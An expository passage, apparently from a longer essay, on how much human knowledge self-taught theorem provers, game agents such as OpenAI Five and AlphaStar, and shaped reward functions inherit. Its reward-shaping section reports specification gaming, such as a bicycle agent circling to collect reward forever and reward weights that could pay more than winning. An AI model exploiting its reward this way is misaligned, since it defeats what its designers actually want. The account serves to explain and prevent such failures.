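The first provers modelled on AlphaGo Zero were trained on human theorems but not on human proofs. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) describes one called rlCoP, which proves a statement by assuming that it is false and looking for a contradiction. Suppose the axioms are "it is raining" and "it is not raining or the street is wet", and rlCoP has to prove that the street is wet. It starts from "the street is not wet" and connects this to the second axiom, which leaves "it is not raining". This contradicts the first axiom, so the proof is finished. Each connection is like a move in a game. Real problems offer many possible connections at each step, and some sequences of connections never end.

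The program explores these moves with Monte Carlo tree search. After each round it trains two predictors on its own attempts, one for which move to try and one for whether a situation is likely to lead to a proof. Kaliszyk and colleagues took 32,524 problems from Mizar's library, trained on 29,272 of them and kept the rest for testing. Every prover could make 200,000 moves per problem:

| Prover | Unseen problems proved, out of 3,252 |
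|---|---|
| Random moves | 431 |
| Tree search without learning | 804 |
| mlCoP, a conventional prover of the same type | 1,143 |
| rlCoP after training | 1,624 |

The trained program proved 42% more problems than mlCoP. It took about four times as long per move, but this probably doesn't cancel the advantage, because allowing mlCoP 20 times as many moves increased the number of problems it proved in the whole collection by only 20%.

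Kaliszyk and colleagues' claim that rlCoP uses practically no domain heuristics is true of its finished search strategy but less true of its inputs. Its predictors receive hand-made features, such as the number of open goals and short patterns of symbols, which the researchers chose after several experiments. Before any learning, the program values a situation at 0.95 to the power of the number of open goals, and the researchers found the 0.95 by trial. Existing automatic provers had already solved the problems, and each problem came with the axioms to use.

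When proving theorems with a large library, much of the difficulty is finding the right theorems to cite. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues worked on this problem in HOL Light, using a benchmark from *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) that was drawn from HOL Light's library. At each step, their prover chooses a tactic and picks from about 10,000 earlier theorems. With reinforcement learning alone, it found so few proofs that it soon had nothing new to learn from.

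To fix this, they added theorems that resemble the current goal. Each symbol gets a weight of log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of theorems and *n* the number that contain the symbol. Among 10,000 theorems, a symbol that occurs in 10 has a weight of 6.9, and one that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Theorems that share rare symbols with the goal therefore score highly. After each successful proof, the program removes the theorems the proof didn't need, so that the network learns to cite only the useful ones.

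| Training | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 7.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with similar theorems added | 56.3% |
| Imitation of human proofs | 49.95% |
| Human proofs and reinforcement learning with similar theorems | 59.9% |

Human proofs were by then almost unnecessary as training examples, but they still had a small part in the system's design. The researchers tested how well three versions of the similarity measure found the theorems that people had cited in their proofs, and kept the best version. A choice among three versions can't carry much information from those proofs into the system.

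The library conveys far more human knowledge. When the prover attempts a theorem, it can cite the theorems that come before it in the benchmark, along with 637 definitions and 2,320 basic theorems. People often add a lemma because a later proof needs it, so a list of lemmas partly outlines the proofs even after the proofs are removed. The similarity measure also benefits from human definitions. Two theorems about orthogonal matrices share a symbol because someone chose to give orthogonality its own symbol. If every definition were written out in basic terms, shared symbols would probably be a much weaker clue. Bansal and colleagues didn't test their prover without the lemmas, so their results don't show how much the lemmas helped.

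These theorem statements could be classed as either human data or design input, because people wrote them but the prover receives them as tasks rather than as examples to copy.

### An agent that invents its own conjectures

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia, Broman and colleagues point out that a board game such as Go always starts from the same position, while a proof starts from a statement that the rules of mathematics don't determine. Even *TacticZero* (2021), which learned to use the proof assistant HOL4 without human proofs, trained on problems that people had written. Poesia and colleagues wanted their agent, Minimo, to find its own problems.

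Minimo is a language model that starts with random parameters and has read no text. It trains in rounds:

1. The model writes 200 conjectures. An untrained model would produce gibberish, so a filter lets it choose only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement.
2. The same model guides a tree search for proofs.
3. The program grades each proof by how unlikely the model thought its steps were. The least likely tenth count as hard, the most likely half as trivial, and the rest as easy.
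4. The model trains on the proofs and on the graded conjectures, and the next round asks it for hard ones.

In the early rounds, the agent could prove only 10–20% of its conjectures. Poesia and colleagues made it learn from the failures too. If the agent tries to prove 2 + 1 = 0, it can't succeed, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. It then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if that had been the goal. Without this relabelling, the agent ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

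They trained agents on three sets of axioms for five rounds each. Proofs of the agents' own conjectures got longer:

| Subject | Average steps, first and last round | Longest proof, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 → 4.21 | 5 → 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 → 3.35 | 4 → 7 |
| Groups | 2.67 → 5 | 4 → 9 |

The agents for logic and arithmetic also got better at proving human-written theorems they had never seen, 35 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final arithmetic agent could prove that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1, the mirror image of Lean's second equation for addition.

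The conjectures were disappointing. In the last round on groups, the one with the longest proof was that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))). Here *e* is the identity, which changes nothing when multiplied, so the statement reduces to *e* = *e*. Poesia and colleagues blame the fixed library. The agent can't add its own theorems or definitions to it, so the easiest way to make a conjecture harder is to make it longer.

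*Peano* (2022), an earlier project by two of Minimo's researchers, trained an agent that turned patterns from its own solutions into new tactics. The agent built up something like a library this way, but it practised on human-written exercises from Khan Academy, a teaching website. Minimo uses Peano's language and list of permitted proof steps.

People still supplied Minimo with the logic and the axioms. Mathematicians had chosen the axioms for groups after finding that the same few assumptions covered many different subjects. The researchers also decided that a good conjecture is hard but provable. This simple standard did not include human interests, and it produced statements that few mathematicians would want to keep.

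### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a loop like AlphaZero's, but it inherits much more than these provers. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
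2. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. Each example pairs the state of a proof with the tactic that a person used next.
3. A separate system, based on Google's language model Gemini, translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean.
4. AlphaProof spent about 80,000 chip-days trying to prove or disprove these statements, and learned from its successes.

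Hubert and colleagues call the first stage an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller formal datasets. The human proof steps were still used in the fourth stage, where they made up 10% of the training data, according to the paper's supplement.

Each original problem has about 80 formal statements, and the translations don't have to be faithful. If a translation leaves out the condition that a number is positive, a true statement may become false, but AlphaProof can still learn by disproving it. The 80 million statements are therefore partly machine-made. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trains on new variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions. This raised its success rate by 15 percentage points on two sets of competition problems, compared with a long search alone. Unlike Minimo's conjectures, all of these statements derive from problems posed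 by people.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, DeepMind's geometry program, it reached the score of a silver medallist, though it took days of computation. The researchers left geometry out of their benchmark of past Olympiad problems because the Mathlib library lacked some of the material that geometry problems need.

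One of AlphaProof's shorter proofs shows how it draws on the library. The problem gives four positive numbers with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* and a sum of 1, and asks for a proof that

(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) × *a*ᵃ *b*ᵇ *c*ᶜ *d*ᵈ < 1

AlphaProof first uses a Mathlib theorem named *Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted*, the four-term version of the rule that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. It follows that *a*ᵃ *b*ᵇ *c*ᶜ *d*ᵈ is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². This bound removes the variable exponents, and a tactic that combines known inequalities finishes the proof. Mathlib also has this theorem for any number of terms, but someone thought the four-term case was worth storing separately.

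### What a library reveals about people

These systems inherit very different amounts:

| System | Human text | Human proofs | Human statements in training | Definitions and axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rlCoP | No | No | 29,272 problems | From Mizar's library |
| Bansal and colleagues' prover | No | Only to choose a design | 10,214 theorems | From HOL Light's library |
| Minimo | No | No | None | Axioms for three subjects |
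| AlphaProof | About 300 billion tokens, including code | About 300,000 steps | About 1 million problems, translated | From Mathlib |

All of them depend on people for definitions or axioms, but this arguably doesn't matter. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, and an alien mathematician who used the same axioms would have to agree with the result. On this view, a library is a collection of facts about numbers and shapes, and a system could learn nothing from it about the people who wrote it.

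Given the axioms and definitions, human opinion cannot change whether a proof exists. But people choose what goes into a proof library, which contains only a few of the infinitely many true statements.

Some of that selection would make sense to any reasoner. Poesia and colleagues note that proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them, so a reasoner with limited time has reason to store useful results. A library built by a non-human reasoner would therefore probably overlap with Mathlib. Minimo's progress on Kleene's theorems also suggests that practice on machine-made statements builds some skill at proving human ones.

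Other choices depend more on the people who made them. Bansal and colleagues observe that mathematicians formalised much of the existing material to reach particular goals, such as proving the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. Olympiad problems must be solvable by gifted teenagers in a few hours, so a million competition and textbook problems contain much indirect evidence about human ability. But training puts little pressure on a prover to infer this, because it rewards proofs and not guesses about why someone posed the problem.

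Researchers could test whether a prover picks up such evidence anyway by pairing library theorems with machine-made ones of the same length, difficulty and usefulness in shortening other proofs. If the prover's internal states helped predict which theorem in each pair came from the library, they would contain some information about human selection beyond these three properties.

Names make a difference only for some learners. rlCoP replaces every symbol with a number, so it gets no information from the word "prime". AlphaProof's network was trained on a great deal of mathematical text, in which phrases like "geometric mean" appear next to explanations and examples, so it can connect a descriptive name to that text. If both systems were retrained with random strings as names, rlCoP should do about as well as before, while AlphaProof would probably do worse.

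Provers learn human style mainly from human proofs, so those trained without them had little chance to pick it up. AlphaProof was trained on human proofs, yet many of its published proofs look nothing like a mathematician's. They use "and" as a variable name, put pointless brackets around expressions and pack long arguments into a single line. AlphaProof may have lost the human style because its reward function subtracts one point for every tactic and does not measure readability.

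## Scripted parts and simplified interfaces in large game-playing agents

Large video games offer far more possible actions than chess or theorem proving, so developers usually simplify them before training. They can use an abstraction, which replaces the full game with a simplified set of situations or actions. They can also use scripted components, whose behaviour is written by programmers rather than learned by the system. AlphaZero needed little of either, because its encoding could express every legal chess move and none of its moves were scripted. OpenAI Five, which in April 2019 became the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esport, relied on both.

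### The version of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a network with about 159 million parameters, using a copy of it for each of the five heroes. The network learned by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It acted 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute game.

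OpenAI Five and its human opponents played a version of the game from which OpenAI had removed some parts. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17. OpenAI also left out items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have made the system more complicated.

Earlier matches had more restrictions. In June 2018, both teams played the same heroes and couldn't become invisible. Until that August, each hero also had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that brings items from the shop, whereas a normal team shares one courier that can die. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the extra couriers kept delivering healing items, so OpenAI Five's heroes could attack constantly instead of having to retreat. Its aggressive style therefore came partly from the simplified rules. Canaan and colleagues report that OpenAI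 dropped most of the restrictions because players complained, but kept the limited choice of heroes.

OpenAI had conflicting evidence on how hard it would be to add more heroes. In short experiments, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But when OpenAI (2019) spent several weeks training the main system with up to 25 heroes, the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and were improving too slowly to reach professional level before the championship match, for reasons OpenAI had not yet worked out.

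### Observations and actions

People play Dota 2 by looking at a screen. OpenAI Five instead received about 16,000 values from the game at each step, covering up to 189 heroes, buildings and other units. For each unit, the values included its position, its attack damage and its health over the last 16 steps. Heroes also had values for their abilities and items, and each hero on OpenAI Five's team had a 14-by-14 grid showing which nearby ground it could cross.

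Programmers calculated some of these values because they expected them to be useful, much as Samuel had with his checkers features. For example, the network received its hero's distance from every unit, the time until an incoming projectile would arrive, and the number of creeps (small computer-controlled soldiers) between its hero and another. A script estimated a few things that the game doesn't show directly, such as how long ago a unit last attacked.

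Berner and colleagues say they did not have OpenAI Five read the screen because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computation. The list of game data it received instead contained only information that a person could also obtain, but a person has to click on units and menus to see much of it. Canaan and colleagues cite a Motherboard article that called OpenAI Five's advantages "basically cheating".

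The researchers also simplified the actions. At each step the network chose a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, and then filled in up to three details:

| Choice | Maximum number of options |
|---|---|
| Primary action | 30 |
| Delay, in frames of the game | 4 |
| Unit to target | 189 |
| Offset from a unit, on a 9-by-9 grid | 81 |

To fire a spell just behind an enemy, for instance, the network would choose the spell, the enemy and a point on a grid around that enemy. It didn't have to learn to move a mouse, but it couldn't aim between grid points.

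Multiplying the options gives 1,837,080 combinations, most of which are useless at any given moment. Hand-written filters removed primary actions that weren't available, for example because a spell was still recharging or had no valid target nearby. In the games against the world champions, an average of 8.1 primary actions remained. With the details of each action included, the average number of available actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

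The researchers gave teleporting its own targeting output after seeing the network fail to learn where to teleport. Teleporting across the map is rare, and when it shared an output with ordinary spells, the training signal from spells overwhelmed the signal from teleporting.

### What the scripts decided

Four kinds of decision remained scripted in the final version of OpenAI Five:

- Each hero improved its abilities in a fixed order.
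- Each hero bought permanent items from a fixed list, while a simple rule replaced healing items and other supplies as the hero used them up.
- A rule kept roughly the most valuable items in the six slots where a hero can use them.
- Hand-written logic controlled the courier.

The shopping script probably contained the most human knowledge about Dota 2. Berner and colleagues call its standard shopping lists "carefully crafted" and thank a player named Michael Cohen for guides and builds. The script also followed a human convention that the players who will end the game with the least wealth usually buy the items that help the whole team. To apply this convention, OpenAI trained the network to predict each hero's final rank in wealth, and the script used these predictions to choose the buyers.

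During training, the program varied the shopping lists at random so that OpenAI Five would meet opponents with different equipment. The new items came from records of what people usually buy for each hero. In a footnote, Berner and colleagues describe this as the only part of the system that relied on data from human games, but elsewhere they write that OpenAI Five trained "without any human gameplay data". The unqualified statement is wrong because the records influenced the games the network learned from, although their effect was probably small and the network didn't imitate anyone's moves.

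OpenAI Five also had no training in choosing heroes, which the two teams do in turn before a match. It learned through self-play with random line-ups, and the researchers then used it to estimate the chance of winning for each of the 4,900,896 possible pairings of teams. A conventional search written by programmers used these estimates to pick the hero with the best chance of winning if the opponents also chose well.

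### Results against professionals and the public

OpenAI Five's results improved greatly between August 2018 and April 2019:

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 2018 | Two teams at The International, the main championship | 0 | 2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
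| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI Five's loss to the commentators came after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it, according to OpenAI (2018). OpenAI attributes the improvement after The International to eight times as much training computation. The scripts for items, abilities and the courier remained throughout, so these results reflect both learned play and scripted decisions.

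Five days after the system beat OG, OpenAI let anyone play against it online for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, some right after the heroes were chosen, and OpenAI counted these as wins. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of them. That team kept split-pushing, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Split-pushing means attacking buildings in different parts of the map while avoiding large fights, which were OpenAI Five's strength. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the system didn't learn during the event, so a team that found a successful method could repeat it.

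PCGamesInsider.biz quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that nobody had found the easy exploits that work against human-programmed bots. This may be true, since split-pushing against a strong team takes skill, but ten wins by the same method suggest a real weakness. The shopping script might have made it worse, because OpenAI Five always bought the same permanent items for a given hero and couldn't change them in response to a strategy. Berner and colleagues don't report whether it lost any games because of this.

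### AlphaStar and the value of human replays

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy every enemy building. DeepMind's system for the game, AlphaStar, began by imitating people. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, as they describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against a varied group of other agents, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of them.

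AlphaStar also used the recordings after the imitation stage. A penalty discouraged it from straying too far from the imitating agent's choices. In some games, it received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a recording. The strategy included the first 20 buildings and units the human player made.

To find out how much each use of human data contributed, the researchers trained smaller versions on one map, with both sides playing the same one of StarCraft's three races:

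| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies from recordings | 1,540 |

A program that does nothing has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the easiest opponent built into the game has 418, so the agent without human data was worse than that opponent. The table also shows that human data helped beyond the start of training. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points when the recordings supplied just the starting point, and another 520 when they continued to guide training.

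Vinyals and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of discovering new strategies. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages it from building them again. It would have to carry out thousands of steps correctly before aircraft helped it win. The agent learns from human games that these strategies exist, and the penalty stops it from abandoning them too early.

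These experiments were much shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so they don't prove that self-play could never master StarCraft II. They also don't show how well an agent trained without recordings would do if people helped it in other ways. OpenAI Five trained without imitation, but it used scripts and received rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold.

OpenAI's and DeepMind's approaches are easiest to compare on decisions about what to buy or build, which are hard to learn because their effects may appear only many minutes later. OpenAI wrote lists of items to buy, while DeepMind used build orders from human games. Both teams supplied human knowledge for a similar problem, but only DeepMind did so mainly through human data.

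### Limits that match human players

DeepMind also made AlphaStar's interface more like a person's. The agent had to move a camera around the map and could not see certain information about enemy units outside the camera's view. It could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. Computing and network delays added about 110 milliseconds before each action, and the agent waited another 370 milliseconds on average between observations.

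An earlier version had no such camera and had looser limits on its actions. In December 2018 it won all ten games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, though Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A prototype with a camera then lost to Komincz. DeepMind developed the final limits with professional players and the game's publisher. Wünsch, who is also an author of the paper, judged them fair.

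The camera made AlphaStar weaker, and so did a stricter limit on actions. Surprisingly, a looser limit also made it weaker. Vinyals and colleagues think this may be because the agent spent more effort on perfecting small fights and less on learning varied strategies. They argue that StarCraft's designers had human speed in mind, so removing the limits would change the nature of the game.

These limits contain information about people because they roughly describe how fast human hands and attention can work. However, AlphaStar only had to play well within them, which didn't require learning where they came from. The recordings influenced its behaviour more directly. The interface still had some superhuman features, such as the ability to select units anywhere on the map, but AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit them. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to what it had learned from human games.

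### Could OpenAI Five have learned what its scripts did?

Berner and colleagues attribute the remaining scripts to the project's history. They started with a few learned actions and gradually added more, then stopped because the system was already superhuman. They believe it could eventually have played even better without scripts. In August 2018, OpenAI said it needed to remove the last of them, but it retired OpenAI Five as a competitor before doing so.

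It did replace one script, which controlled buyback. A player whose hero has died can pay gold to bring it back immediately, and using this well means judging whether the hero is needed now or the gold will be worth more later. When the researchers first let the network decide, it did worse than the script. Both sides in self-play now misused buyback, so the network began adapting the rest of its strategy to games full of such mistakes, and its overall skill fell.

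The researchers then let the network control buyback in a slowly increasing share of its training games, from none to all. If its rating dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly. By the time OpenAI Five played OG, the network made this decision itself.

This shows that OpenAI Five could take over a scripted decision without a lasting loss of skill, but not how much learning improved on the script. The system's rating began to rise faster around that time, but OpenAI also moved to a new version of Dota 2. The researchers also rated all the older networks under the final rules, which put those networks at a disadvantage.

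OpenAI later trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch in the final environment. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five and won more than 98% of its games against the final version. The network controlled buyback in that environment, so Rerun apparently learned it without starting from a script. But it still used scripts for shopping, abilities and the courier.

Buyback is also a much simpler decision than choosing what to buy over a whole game. A network might struggle to learn which items to buy through self-play, as the AlphaStar agent trained without human data struggled with StarCraft II as a whole. More computation might solve this, but Berner and colleagues also found that a network can quickly learn never to use a new action, even in the few situations where it would help. More training with the same method could reinforce this avoidance.

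Rerun had a similar problem with Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and can then be picked up by enemies. OpenAI Five had coped with this item when the researchers added it months into training, but Rerun had it from the start and began to get worse as its heroes used it. The researchers solved the problem by banning the item.

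## Reward functions as statements of what designers want

OpenAI's scripts made some of OpenAI Five's decisions, and the system's reward function influenced how the network learned to make the others. AlphaZero's reward was sparse, meaning that it came only at the end of the game, and it depended only on the result. For harder tasks, designers usually add rewards for events along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, requires someone to decide which events matter and how much.

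In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a paper on a small real-time strategy game, the researchers gave their program 10 points for winning and subtracted 10 for losing. It also earned 1 point for each resource, worker or valid attack, 0.2 for each building and 4 for each combat unit. The researchers picked these numbers by hand, with very little tuning. Three combat units therefore earned more than a victory, and the researchers acknowledge that a program could gain more by collecting these smaller rewards than by winning. They avoided a much larger reward for winning because large numbers seemed, anecdotally, to make learning worse.

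### Shaping that leaves the best strategy unchanged

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. Suppose such a program gets 1 point for each metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away. A lap that takes it 10 metres closer and 10 metres back earns 10 points, so it can earn more by circling than by riding to the goal.

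Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which expresses how promising the situation looks. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ*, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With *γ* = 1, the program then gains a point for each metre closer and loses one for each metre away, so a lap earns nothing.

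The same cancellation happens in general. Over *n* steps, the extra rewards add up to

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task ends in a situation with a potential of zero, the first term on the right disappears. It also shrinks to nothing if the task goes on forever, *γ* is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. What remains, −Φ(*s*₀), depends only on where the learner started. If the starting potential is −5, a strategy worth 0.8 becomes worth 5.8 and a strategy worth 0.6 becomes worth 5.6. The better strategy is still better.

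Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards may make a worse strategy score highest, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Some other changes may be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best strategies in each task.

Shaping rewards based on a potential don't change which strategy is best, but they can change how quickly a program finds it. Many reinforcement learners store Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but takes its initial Q-values from the potential. Adding the rewards is therefore equivalent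 to filling in some of the learner's estimates before it has any experience, so it is hard to call such a learner a blank slate.

### The exchange rates in OpenAI Five's reward

Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI Five's reward loosely on potentials, but they note that the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a hero who loses gold keeps the reward for having earned it. They constructed the reward once, at the start of the project, from team members' familiarity with Dota 2, and made only minor changes when new versions of the game came out. These are some of the weights:

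| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
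| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | That hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | That hero |
| Each experience point gained | 0.002 | That hero |

Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. A death subtracts as much reward as about 167 units of gold add (1 / 0.006), not counting the lost health, which has its own weight. One unit of gold adds as much reward as three experience points. When the courier dies, each of the five heroes loses 2 points of reward, so the team loses 10, as much as for ten deaths.

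These rates reflect the designers' opinions about Dota 2. The designers made third-tier towers, which stand at the edge of the enemy base, worth twice as much as the outermost towers. But they made fourth-tier towers, which stand beside the main building, worth 2.25 points, the same as the outermost. Players usually divide up the lanes, the main paths between the two bases, at the start of a game. OpenAI Five's lane assignments varied at random between training games, but the penalty for seven seconds in the wrong lane was still slightly larger than the penalty for dying.

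The negative reward for killing an enemy looks like a mistake, but a kill also brings gold and experience. Berner and colleagues thought these rewards were too high by themselves, so they subtracted 0.6, the value of 100 gold. They made a similar correction for killing creeps. The reward for health expresses another judgment, that health matters more when a hero has little left. It is

2 × [*x* + 1 − (1 − *x*)⁴] / 2

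where *x* is the fraction of health remaining. Falling from full health to half costs 0.56 points, and losing the other half costs 1.44. The researchers never tuned this formula.

The relative values of the rewards also change during a game. Heroes become far more powerful over time, so most of the reward would otherwise come late and training would neglect the opening. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Destroying a barracks is worth more than winning at the start, but less within four minutes, and only 1.3 points after half an hour. They also subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes, so the full effect of an event depends on what the other side gains from it.

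Another setting, which they called team spirit, controlled how far heroes shared their rewards:

*r*ᵢ = (1 − *τ*)*ρ*ᵢ + *τρ̄*

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the reward hero *i* earned, *ρ̄* is the team's average and *τ* is the team spirit. If one hero earns 100 gold, worth 0.6 points, and the others earn nothing, that hero keeps all 0.6 points when *τ* is 0, while each of the five heroes gets 0.12 when *τ* is 1. The researchers ultimately wanted heroes to act for the whole team, but a lower *τ* gave clearer feedback early in training, when each hero was still learning to fight.

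To see what the shaping contributed, Berner and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that rewarded only the result of the game. The program also took account of rewards up to about an hour ahead, instead of the usual three minutes. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on a rating scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat OG 254. But it needed far more games than the version with shaping, and it seemed weaker in the opening. A program can therefore learn to play without the designers' opinions about gold and towers, though it is still unclear whether one could reach championship level without them.

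### Whether a reward conveys only a goal

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes advice from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". If real rewards followed this advice, they would give a program a goal, such as winning at Dota 2, but no knowledge of how to reach it.

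*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this idea. In its model, a designer's true preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximises a proxy reward that approximates them. The model assumes that the proxy is statistically independent of the environment given the true preferences. Someone who already knew exactly what the designer wanted would therefore learn nothing about how the environment works from the reward.

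AlphaZero's reward for winning fits this assumption well, since it contains no information about how to win. OpenAI Five's reward doesn't fit it, because the weights also contain the information that gold is useful, that losing couriers is harmful and that some towers matter more than others. OpenAI wanted virtual gold only as a means of winning. Potential-based rewards are an even clearer exception, because they leave the best strategy unchanged and can only provide guidance, good or bad, about how to find it. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto also depart from their own advice by giving one of their example programs a bonus for exploring.

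The objection is still partly right, because a reward conveys much less about *how* to do something than a script or a recorded game does. OpenAI Five was rewarded for gaining gold, but it had to learn for itself how to time an attack on a creep or escape from an ambush.

### Good manners and smooth movement

Some rewards contain information about people because the goal involves them. Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI program that races cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo, learned from its own driving. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its hand-tuned reward function, which gave points for progress along the track and took them away for leaving the course, hitting walls or skidding.

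A program with only these rewards could learn to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision to get past. The researchers added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. Overtaking and then falling back therefore earned nothing overall, which prevented the kind of loop the bicycle program had found.

Fair driving was harder to define because racing rules allow some contact, and stewards judge each incident in context, including what happened to the cars afterwards. The researchers first tried to base penalties on who was to blame, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting programs much too aggressive. They then penalised Sophy for every collision, whether or not it was at fault. An additional penalty for running into the car ahead grew with the square of the difference in speed, so it was four times as large at a difference of 20 km/h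 as at 10 km/h.

On the fast Sarthe circuit, raising the general collision penalty made Sophy drive timidly, so the researchers instead added a penalty for "unsporting" collisions. It covered hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, and any collision in a bend unless an opponent had hit Sophy from behind.

Four copies of Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the rematch in October by 104 to 52 after several improvements. In the last race of the rematch, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties from the reward function in tests, Sophy became more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged its driving much too unsporting. Its sportsmanship therefore came largely from those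 penalties, which roughly summarize what people consider fair, though Sophy only had to learn which kinds of contact lowered its reward.

Rewards for walking robots often include terms for how the robot should move as well as where it should go. A simplified version is

reward for the right speed − *a* × (change in motor commands)² − *b* × (tilt)² − *c* × (motor force)²

The first penalty encourages smooth movement. If a command changes by 1 in a single step, the penalty is *a*, but if the change is spread over ten equal steps, the penalty is 0.01*a* per step, or 0.1*a* in total. The second penalty keeps the body level, and the third saves energy. Much of this is practical knowledge about machines, such as that jerky movements wear out motors and a tilting robot may fall. The penalties can also reflect taste, for instance if designers increase the one for tilting because people find an upright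 robot less alarming. The formula alone doesn't show whether designers chose *b* to protect the robot or to please the people around it.

### How people choose the numbers

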